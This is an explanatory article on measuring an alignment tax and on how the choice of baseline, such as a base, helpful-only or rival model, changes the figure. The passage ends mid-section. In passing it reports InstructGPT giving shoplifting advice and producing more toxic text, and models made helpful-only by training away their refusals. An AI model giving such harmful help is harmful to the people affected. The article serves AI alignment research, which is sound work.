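# Choosing the unaligned baseline for measuring an alignment tax

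## What an alignment tax is and which questions it can answer

An alignment tax is any disadvantage that results from making an artificial intelligence (AI) system aligned, which means getting it to do what its developers and users intend and to avoid causing harm. An aligned system may score lower on a programming test than it otherwise would have, cost more to build or run, or reach its users later. Some writers call this a safety tax. Measuring it requires comparing the aligned system with a second system, the unaligned baseline. The baseline may be a real model or an imagined one, and the choice of baseline can turn a large tax into a small one, or into a gain.

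### How developers build and align a language model

Most measurements concern large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to help. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 for language ability and then gave it "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant whose behavior matches the company's written values.

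Post-training often begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers to sample requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may follow. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Some of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A helpful-only model has instead learned to assist with every request, including harmful ones.

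Safeguards are controls around a finished model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, and they don't change the network itself. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it changed the model but kept the biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5. According to the November 2025 update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers increasingly layer measures in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

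Alignment work therefore happens in several places, including post-training, which is also used to improve capabilities. The 2026 edition of that report found that capability gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's article *AI Safety Report 2026*. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model therefore shows the combined effect of training that made it safer and training that made it better at mathematics.

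### Where the term came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, made the underlying argument in an essay that the EA Forum's entry on *alignment tax* dates to February 22, 2017. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, both trying to build an AI of very high general ability. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of producing an aligned system. The other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky held that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued largely by analogy. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs unusual amounts of testing, and some nearly bug-free NASA software cost a hundred times as much per line as ordinary code. His estimate is not a measurement, but it compares projects with the same ideas and roughly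 equal computing power, which many later figures do not.

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is from a talk the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on August 29, 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He had already described possibly unaligned AI as the benchmark that alignment researchers must compete with. In the talk, he distinguished two responses to the tax. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

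In a comment on Christiano's post of the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah points to a limit on what counts as part of the tax. On Christiano's overview slide, the tax applies to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want, and not to competence, the problem of getting it to succeed. On that view, money spent making a model more reliable at arithmetic is not part of the tax, even if a safety team spends it.

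The meaning then narrowed. Wiktionary's later quotations include a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training models to follow instructions. Both use the term for capability that a trained model loses, and Wiktionary's definition covers only a cost to capabilities. LessWrong's entry on *Alignment Tax* keeps the older, broader meaning, which includes extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. According to the entry, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax alignment destroys all the performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

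Researchers still use the word "tax" in other ways. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it for the changes in a model's other values when training increases one value, scaled by how far the target value moved. This also compares the model before and after training, but it measures values rather than capability.

### Three taxes and a formula

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

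A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have taken a much smaller share of its budget.

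A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. The steps run largely in sequence, from collecting prompts and demonstrations through training the reward model to human evaluation, and most need some debugging. The whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. Once OpenAI could reuse its code and data, getting a fairly good model took three months.

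A *performance tax* is a loss of performance that alignment causes, "compared to an unaligned baseline". Write S for the score on some test, *a* for the aligned system and *b* for the baseline. The performance tax is then

T(b) = S(b) − S(a).

A positive number is a loss, and a negative number, called a negative tax, means that the aligned system scores higher than the baseline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses the opposite order, calculating the change in capability by subtracting the starting model's score from the fine-tuned model's score, so a loss of 5 points appears as −5 where T(b) would be +5. A reader who takes numbers from several papers has to check the order of subtraction in each one.

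The letter in the brackets is there because the tax has no value until someone fills it in. Suppose an aligned assistant scores 70 on some test. Against a base model that scores 55, its tax is −15. Against a helpful-only model that scores 71, the tax is 1, and against an imagined system that would have scored 78, it is 8. The assistant is the same in all three cases. For any two baselines,

T(b₁) − T(b₂) = S(b₁) − S(b₂),

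because the aligned system's score cancels. When two people agree on how well the aligned system did and still disagree about its tax, their whole disagreement is about the baseline.

A published paper can define the tax with one baseline and measure it with another. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the score of a pretrained model minus the score of the same model after safety training, which is T(b) with the base model as *b*. But its experiments start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are already assistants. On the Llama model, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on safety data lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67.28 to 43.25, a tax of about 24 points against the released assistant. If the underlying base model would have scored 30 (an invented figure), the tax by the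 paper's own formula would be about −13.

The experiment is valid, but it measures what a further round of safety training does to an existing assistant, which is not what the formula describes. The word "base" is similarly misleading in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), where the "base reference model" is also an instruction-tuned assistant.

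The measured tax also depends on the test. In that same Llama run, the tax was only about 2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and −4 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Sun and colleagues also report an average *gain* of 19.74% for the run, which pools the general tests with the safety tests on which the model improved. They advise readers to rely on the individual scores, which seems right. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a similar spread for DPO on one model with four billion parameters. Performance stayed equivalent to within 5 points on an extraction task, fell slightly on a task involving the data format JSON, and degraded severely on a routing task. The size of the spread may not carry over to larger systems, since the model was small and there were only three tasks, but it is reason enough to name the test when reporting any tax.

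### The baseline as a control group

The subtraction requires an estimate of how the system would have performed if nobody had aligned it. In a drug trial, a control group stands in for the patients as they would have been without the drug. The comparison works if the two groups are alike in every other way. If the treated patients are in their twenties and the untreated patients are in their sixties, the result mostly reflects the difference in age.

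An unaligned baseline does the control group's job, and it can fail in the same way. Let *a₀* be the aligned system as it would have been with the alignment work left out and nothing else changed. Any tax then splits into two parts:

T(b) = [S(a₀) − S(a)] + [S(b) − S(a₀)].

The difference S(a₀) − S(a) is how much alignment lowered the score. The difference S(b) − S(a₀) comes from everything else that separates the chosen baseline from the aligned system, such as size, training data, the skill of whoever wrote the prompts, or six more months of engineering. If *b* is a base model, this second difference is probably large and negative on many tests, because the base model also lacks the post-training unrelated to safety. If *b* is a stronger company's product, it may be large and positive. Often *a₀* does not exist, because training a large model a second time only to measure the effect of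 alignment is expensive, and a company may not want to own the resulting model.

Leike uses three different baselines in his essay without noting the changes. His formal definition of the performance tax uses the pretrained model. He later says that the restrictions on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, made it perform worse on some legitimate uses than it could have without them, so the baseline there is the same model without the restrictions. He then compares DALL·E 2's adoption with that of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two rival products with fewer restrictions, and notes that other differences between the products may explain the gap. Each comparison suits the point he is making, but the three would give different values for the tax.

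### Choosing the question first

S(b) − S(a₀) is not always contamination. A customer choosing between two assistants, for example, does not care why one is better. So the first decision in measuring a tax is what the number will be used for, and four uses are common.

A developer deciding whether to keep a particular alignment step needs a comparison that isolates the effect of that step. The natural control is a matched run, a training run identical to the aligned one except that the step is omitted or replaced with neutral data. If the step is refusal training, a helpful-only model may serve as the control, and if it is a classifier around the finished model, the developer can switch the classifier off.

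A company may instead worry that customers will leave. According to Leike, if several companies have equally capable pretrained models and alignment makes one company's model perform worse on some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to a competitor with a less aligned model. Switching between models offered through an API is easy, and he thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market. Customers can't switch to a matched run that the developer keeps on its own servers, so the baseline for this question is whatever they would use instead.

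Governments and the public may ask how much capability society forgoes because developers put effort into alignment. Answering this requires a comparison with a capability-only system, the hypothetical system developers would have built if they had used the same resources but put none into alignment. Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project is similar. Leaving out one training step is not enough, because the people, computing and months that went into alignment could have gone into making the system more capable. Nobody can test a capability-only system, so any figure will be an estimate with wide error bars.

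Another question, a scientific one, is what fine-tuning does to a network. The obvious control here is the model just before fine-tuning, or the base model if the question is about post-training as a whole. The score is only part of the evidence, because two different things can lower it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge, from the alignment tax, in which the knowledge survives but is harder to bring out. It proposes telling them apart by checking how well the model still predicts its pretraining text, because prediction gets sharply worse after forgetting but holds steady when training has only suppressed an ability.

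That division is probably too simple. Sun and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the tax to forgetting, which occurs when safety updates disturb directions in the network that support general skills. They say other possible causes include data selection and badly calibrated refusals. The distinction still matters in practice, because better prompting might recover a suppressed ability but could do little for an erased one.

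| Question | Baseline to start from | What the tax then includes |
|---|---|---|
| Should the developer keep this training step? | Matched run without the step | The effect of that step |
| What does training to refuse cost? | Helpful-only model | Refusals, plus any side effects of learning them |
| What do the safeguards cost? | The same model with safeguards off | Requests blocked or rerouted, added delay and running costs |
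| Will customers leave? | The rival product they would choose | Every difference between the two products |
| How much capability does society forgo? | Capability-only system | Whatever the alignment budget could have bought instead |
| What does fine-tuning do to a network? | The model just before it, or the base model for all of post-training | Lost, suppressed and newly learned abilities together |

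### Cost and delay need a baseline too

The same problem arises when the tax is measured in money or time, since a delay of nine months has to be measured from some baseline's completion date. The subtraction is reversed here, so the tax is the aligned project's cost or completion date minus the baseline's, and a positive number is again a loss.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares AI systems in three ways. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it before the competition or not much later. Which kind decides the outcome depends on the contest. In one of the paper's scenarios, a single AI system improves itself so rapidly that whoever finishes first gains control of the future. A project that finishes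 100 days after its rival loses, even if its system is twice as capable and costs half as much. In another, AI systems spread through the world economy over several decades, and a 100-day delay hardly matters compared with price and quality.

Kokotajlo always compares against a competing system, while Yudkowsky compared against a twin project with equal resources, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same delay. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, connects them through "training competitiveness", which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a given training procedure without losing that lead. Suppose alignment work delays a lab by nine months. Its delay relative to its own unaligned twin is nine months regardless of what anyone else does, but it still finishes first if its nearest rival is a year behind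 and not if the rival is six months behind.

Hubinger's other criterion, performance competitiveness, is whether the finished system could fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill. This hardly requires comparing it with a rival system, but it does rule out some baselines that look cheap. For example, Hubinger considers a proposal that relies on reinforcement learning in complex environments, which could cost far more than plain language modeling. He points out that the lower cost of language modeling doesn't matter if language modeling alone cannot produce a system that does the work.

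Developers can also reduce one part of an alignment tax by increasing another. Sun and colleagues tested a training rule that removes from each safety update the part most likely to disturb general abilities. With supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rule cut the drop in IFEval score from about 7 points to 1.3, but in their comparison of training times it took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes. The standard remedy, mixing in general data, took over four hours, and the IFEval score fell by nearly 11 points. A table of scores alone would leave out the extra training time. It would also leave out engineering effort, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts as part of the safety tax on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits easily into their existing training process.

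How much each of these taxes matters depends on what the AI is used for. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research, which has no customers to lose. If the computing for that research would otherwise be 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a performance tax of 1,000% raises it to only 11%, which a developer could perhaps afford. Delay is a bigger problem for this use, because if alignment research falls behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike expected to be very difficult to coordinate.

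## The raw pretrained model as baseline

Researchers most often measure an alignment tax against the base model, mainly because developers have already built it in order to make the assistant. The comparison therefore requires little more than a second round of testing. The base model also has the same size, architecture and pretraining data as the finished assistant, which removes many of the differences that separate two companies' products. And because it comes before post-training, it seems like a natural starting point for measuring what post-training changed.

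### Continuing text instead of answering

A base model often doesn't attempt the task it is given. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none. Both are reasonable continuations, since story assignments often come in lists and questions about code often come from exams. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) printed these examples beside the output of InstructGPT, which wrote the story and explained the list, though not quite correctly. They chose the prompts to illustrate this difference, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

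A base model can score low because it lacks the ability being tested or because it did not attempt the task. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis with 222 questions, human graders gave Ministral 3 14B Base 2.5% of the available marks and DeepSeek V3 Base 2.7%, because the models' answers rarely contained the analysis that the questions asked for. The post-trained versions scored far higher, although they also had different prompts and output limits. When the baseline is this close to zero, the measured tax is roughly the negative of the assistant's score. Safety training could have lowered that score by several points, and the comparison would still show a large gain.

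### An alignment prompt, with and without

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made one of the first measurements of an alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They used Anthropic's pretrained models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their main alignment method was a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they ran the same tests with and without it.

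On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, perhaps because they handled the long prompt poorly. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it, so their alignment tax was negative. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than the prompt did.

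For this experiment, the unprompted model is close to an ideal control. The two systems differ in almost nothing except the prompt and its dialogue layout, so the baseline *b* is nearly the same as *a₀*, the aligned system with only the alignment work removed. But the intervention was mild. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still carry an alignment tax. The programming models had also been trained further on Python code, so they were not strictly raw.

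The researchers left the unprompted base model out of the tests in which people talked to the models, because it would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or marked the end of its turn. Instead, they gave the weaker comparison model a prompt with one example conversation. Raters seemed to like it less than the model with the full prompt, but even this "unaligned" model had received some of the prompting being tested.

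### InstructGPT: preferred by users, worse at translation

InstructGPT was a much larger intervention. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and rank outputs, then trained GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the prompted GPT-3 with 175 billion.

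The test prompts came mostly from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself, and the results did not change significantly. If we score each model by its share of comparisons won, and GPT-3 gets the remaining 15%, InstructGPT's tax on usefulness is 15 − 85 = −70 points.

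The tax was positive on several standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic. HellaSwag tests common-sense predictions about what happens next.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | Tax | After RLHF with pretraining text | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
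| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 51.95 | 17.80 | 69.93 | −0.18 |
| French–English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 13.35 | 36.76 | 3.17 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 7.49 | 33.34 | 1.93 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 | 82.0 | −2.9 |

The last two columns show the effect of a remedy. Besides the reward, ordinary RLHF includes a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model that the training started from. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Training then maximizes the average of

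r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + γ log π(z),

where *x* is a prompt, *y* the model's answer, *r* the reward, π the model in training, π₀ the supervised model and *z* a passage of pretraining text. The constants β and γ set the strength of the drift penalty and of the pretraining term. The researchers also tried simply raising β, but on their smallest model even 100 times the usual value did not recover the lost scores, and it made the answers worse by the reward model's standard.

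Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the performance loss and left raters' preferences about the same. It also doubled the training time, so part of the performance tax became a development tax. Even so, the final reinforcement learning run for the largest model used only 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. This figure leaves out staff, labelers and failed experiments, which is presumably why Leike's guess for the whole project was higher.

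The tax left after the remedy depends on the prompt as well as the model. On DROP, it was 1.9 points with solved examples in the prompt and 12.3 without them. On SQuADv2, it was roughly zero with them and about 4.5 without.

The same pair of models thus had a large negative tax on usefulness and a positive one on translation. Which matters more depends on how people use the model. By the contractors' labels, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A customer who mainly needed French translated might reasonably have stayed with GPT-3. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike describes the usability tax as "quite significantly negative" for most uses and thinks most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if the base model could use much more computing power for each answer.

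### GPT-4: the same exam average, worse calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%, a tax of −0.3 points. OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially change the model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average, and in both directions. On AP Microeconomics, an American school exam, the score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while on AP Chemistry it rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. The base model did better on 15 of the 28 exams even though its average was slightly lower. Many of these differences are probably noise, because the exams were short. The microeconomics section had 30 questions, so a tax of 13.3 points amounts to four questions. On the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions,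 the assistant's apparent gain of 12 points amounts to three. The average is a safer figure than any single exam score, because a reader could find evidence for almost any tax by choosing one exam from the list.

However, the average comes from a multiple-choice format that suits base models. The prompt contained a series of solved exam questions with explanations, so the next answer was the natural continuation. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other free responses because its method of collecting them probably favored a model trained to follow instructions. The result is good evidence that RLHF did little to change GPT-4's ability to pick correct answers on exams, but it doesn't show how the two models compare on longer work.

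Post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives its answers an 80% probability, about 80% of them are right. On a subset of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the base model was highly calibrated and the post-trained model was significantly less so. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF improved its score substantially. Measuring honesty by calibration would therefore show a positive alignment tax, while using TruthfulQA would show a negative one.

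*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction tuning and RLHF still harm calibration even when they improve accuracy. It attributes this to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing. If that is right, much of the calibration loss comes from pursuing capability scores and has little to do with safety. The paper cites OpenAI's result for its main claim, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), however, tested another pair, Llama 2 and its chat version. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, and combining several paraphrases did not improve its calibration much. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

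### Fewer distinct answers

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, used the base model to measure a different loss, in the variety of a model's answers. Some methods detect when a model is unsure by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. These methods fail if the model gives the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct. Liu gave 200 questions from TruthfulQA to Qwen3-14B-Base and its post-trained version, collected ten answers per question from each model, and grouped similar answers into clusters. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters out of ten and the post-trained model 3.58, a tax of 5.68 clusters. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model.

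Liu defines the tax as 1 − D/N, where D is the number of clusters and N the number of answers. This formula includes no baseline. The average tax is about 0.64 for the post-trained model and about 0.07 for the base model, which has had no post-training. Only the difference between the two is evidence of the effect of post-training.

The difference also depends heavily on answer length. Liu's main measure puts two answers in the same cluster when they share enough two-character sequences, and short answers overlap more easily. In a smaller test with 50 questions, the post-trained model averaged 3.02 clusters with a limit of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), 7.46 at 100 tokens and 8.30 at 200. Much of the gap disappears in longer answers. Some of the sameness is real, since the post-trained model still produced a single cluster for 8% of the questions at 200 tokens, while the base model's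 rate stayed near zero. Clustering by meaning also showed more repetition than clustering by spelling, because the post-trained model often expressed one answer in several ways.

The experiments support a weaker conclusion than Liu's, which is that alignment caused the drop, and specifically DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's developers have not published the intermediate versions of the 14-billion-parameter model, so Liu looked at two other families where each training stage is available. In the first, Mistral's base model averaged 9.28 clusters, a version with supervised fine-tuning averaged 8.63, and Zephyr, which adds DPO, averaged 8.01. The two stages therefore reduced variety by about the same amount. The evidence against DPO is the number of questions with a single cluster, which rose from none of the 200 in the base model to three (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and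 eight (4.0%) after DPO.

In the second family, Tülu 3, by contrast, the finished model did not differ significantly from its base. The base model averaged 9.46 clusters. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 9.02, and the later stages, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, raised it to 9.31. The reduction in variety seems to depend on the details of the training recipe.

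None of these experiments removes safety training while keeping the rest, and Liu acknowledges that they do not separate RLHF from other parts of the process, so the drop in Qwen is best described as an effect of post-training as a whole. The drop may not hurt every user. If all ten answers correctly say that swallowed watermelon seeds are harmless, someone who wanted that fact is no worse off, but a program that estimates uncertainty from disagreement among the answers no longer has a signal to use.

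Liu also finds that instruct models from the Llama and Mistral families are all less varied than the Qwen base model. This comparison gives up the main advantage of a base model, that it shares the aligned model's pretraining, so the difference could come from model family and size as much as from anything done after pretraining.

### Whether the gap is the price of safety

The main objection to this baseline is that post-training mixes training for usefulness with training for safety. InstructGPT is an especially clear case because its training included so little for safety. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, whereas InstructGPT gave advice. When told to complete sentences in a biased and offensive way, the 175-billion-parameter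 InstructGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT did get worse at translation and reading comprehension, but not because it learned to refuse.

One reply is that helpfulness is part of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment as acting in line with the user's intentions, and by that definition a model that answers a question with more questions is badly misaligned. The large negative tax on usefulness is then a benefit of alignment. This reply seems right for InstructGPT, whose training mostly taught it to do what people asked. It works less well for later assistants, whose post-training also adds skills that Christiano's division counts as competence.

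A comparison with the base model mixes the effects of instruction tuning and safety training, so it usually understates the alignment tax, but it can also overstate it. Instruction tuning itself lowers scores on some narrow tests, and the comparison attributes that loss to alignment. A version of GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning scored 35.07 on French translation, nearly 5 points below the base model. Without evidence about the training's other effects, a figure measured against a base model therefore can't serve as either an upper or a lower limit on the alignment tax.

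### Base models that already refuse

The second objection is that recent base models are not free of alignment either. Their pretraining text comes largely from the internet, which now contains many conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. A model that learns to continue such conversations also learns how the assistant in them behaves, including when it refuses.

*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. Chat training therefore raised refusals of harmful requests by 42 percentage points, compared with 90 if the baseline were a hypothetical model that never refuses. In two of the model families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, chat training appeared to strengthen a mechanism that the base model already had. When the experimenters took the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in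 the chat model and added it to the base model, the base model refused too.

Text copied from ChatGPT is probably only part of the reason base models refuse harmful requests. Pythia 12B was pretrained on the Pile, a dataset that predates ChatGPT. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, the experimenter reports that Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labeled the speakers as "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when given a longer prompt that described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of those refusals made little sense. Another commenter points out that human assistants in ordinary writing also decline improper requests, so a model could pick up some of this behavior without reading any AI output. The Pythia result also means that a prompt intended to make a base model answer questions can make it behave more like an aligned one.

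Training on harmless data can also bring out a base model's tendency to refuse. Researchers who study helpful-only models found that some base models often refused harmful requests after instruction tuning on only ordinary mathematics problems. A comparison version of those models would not be fully unaligned even if its training included no examples of refusal.

Developers can also put alignment into pretraining on purpose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests a method that adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions trained with the method. Such effects can persist through post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* found that a model pretrained on filtered text with added examples of well-behaved AI had a misalignment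 rate of about 9% after post-training, compared with 39% for an unfiltered one under the same system prompt. If the assistant and its baseline share a pretraining run of this kind, any capability lost during that run lowers both scores, so the measured tax could be zero however large the loss.

Using an older base model, such as Pythia or the first LLaMA, avoids most of the contamination but introduces differences in size, data and general ability. For a current assistant, those differences would probably have a far larger effect than alignment. It is more practical to keep the assistant's own base model and test how often it already refuses, using the same prompt as in the capability tests.

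Outsiders often can't do even that, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom release the base versions of their leading models. The GPT-4 comparison exists because OpenAI ran it internally and published the scores. Independent researchers mostly work with model families whose base versions can be downloaded, such as Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. Liu's results differ so much between families that a tax measured on one of these is weak evidence about a closed model trained differently.

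## The helpful-only model as baseline

Unlike a base model, a helpful-only model reliably attempts the task, and it differs from the finished assistant mainly in that it hasn't been trained to refuse. Comparing it with the assistant therefore comes much closer to measuring what a developer gives up to keep the model from helping people do harm.

A tax measured against the base model hides this price inside a larger number. If *h* is the helpful-only model and *a* the aligned one, then

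S(base) − S(a) = [S(base) − S(h)] + [S(h) − S(a)].

The first bracket is the effect of learning to be useful. It is usually a large gain, which counts as a negative tax. The second is T(h), the tax against the helpful-only model. With the invented scores from the opening section (55 for the base model, 71 for the helpful-only model and 70 for the assistant), the equation becomes −15 = −16 + 1. Harmlessness training lowered the score by one point, but the base-model comparison shows only a gain of 15.

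T(h) can come from refusals, when the assistant declines a question it could have answered, or from side effects, when refusal training changes how well the model answers everything else. The contribution of refusals is easy to estimate. Suppose a fraction *q* of a test touches on sensitive subjects, both models would get a fraction *p* of those questions right if they tried, and they refuse fractions r(a) and r(h) of them. Refusals then add

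q × p × [r(a) − r(h)]

to the tax. If 5% of the questions are sensitive, *p* is 80%, the assistant refuses 40% of them and the helpful-only model refuses none, this comes to 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 1.6 points. Side effects and noise account for the rest. The split is useful because a developer can reduce unnecessary refusals by drawing the line better, while a general loss of skill calls for a change in the training method.

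A helpful-only model is already well aligned by Ouyang and colleagues' definition. T(h) measures only the tax from harmlessness, so measuring the tax from alignment in their wider sense requires another comparison.

### Leaving out refusal training or undoing it

Some helpful-only models never had harmlessness training. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes models that Anthropic trained with RLHF on judgments of helpfulness alone and then used as the starting point for harmless assistants. Such a model is close to the ideal control, *a₀*.

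Other helpful-only models are made from finished assistants by training the refusals away or altering the network to suppress them. These make worse baselines. If harmlessness training damaged a skill, teaching the model to comply again won't necessarily restore it. Any damage that remains lowers both models' scores, so the measured tax leaves it out. Removing the refusals can also damage skills. Suppose a model would have scored 75 without harmlessness training, that training lowered its score by 3 points, and removing the refusals lowered it by another 2. The assistant scores 72 and the helpful-only version 70, so the measured tax is −2, although the real loss was 3.

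Developers may not have a helpful-only model to use as a baseline. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out that a company may train a model for several objectives at once, including refusal. No stage of that training yields a model that is useful but has not yet learned to refuse, so the company has to build one specially. Bowen and colleagues also say that this model should be at least about as capable as the released one on uncontroversial subjects. That requirement is sensible when testing for danger but bad when measuring an alignment tax, because testers who reject every baseline that scores below the assistant can never find a negative tax.

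Retraining from the base model doesn't fully solve the problem, because some base models already tend to refuse. Researchers who trained base models to comply with harmful requests also often got more misbehavior than when they started from a finished assistant.

### Gains and losses in one early paper

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) compared aligned models with both kinds of baseline in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and found a loss against one and a gain against the other. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful answer, so that training could steer away from it. The researchers trained some models on only the helpfulness judgments and others on both sets of judgments.

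Whether training produced a tax or a gain relative to base models depended on model size. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a trivia quiz. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy after training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples and did about as well as the base models when it contained some. They called the gains "alignment bonuses" and warned that research on small models alone could be misleading.

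The same training modestly improved a 52-billion-parameter code model on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. But the original code model did slightly better than the trained one when its prompt described a helpful assistant and included a couple of coding examples. Prompting the baseline therefore changed the measured tax from negative to slightly positive.

The comparison with the helpful-only baseline relied on crowdworkers' preferences rather than the seven standard tests. Crowdworkers judging only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only models, so harmlessness training had a positive alignment tax by this measure. Bai and colleagues thought the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness was real and that caution might reduce performance "on the margin".

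A further experiment pointed the other way. The researchers hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations, then asked crowdworkers to choose between the writers' answers and the models'. The helpful and harmless model won 56% of the time and the helpful-only model 51%, a tax of −5 points. The paper also uses Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, in which a lead of *d* points gives an expected share of wins equal to

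1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

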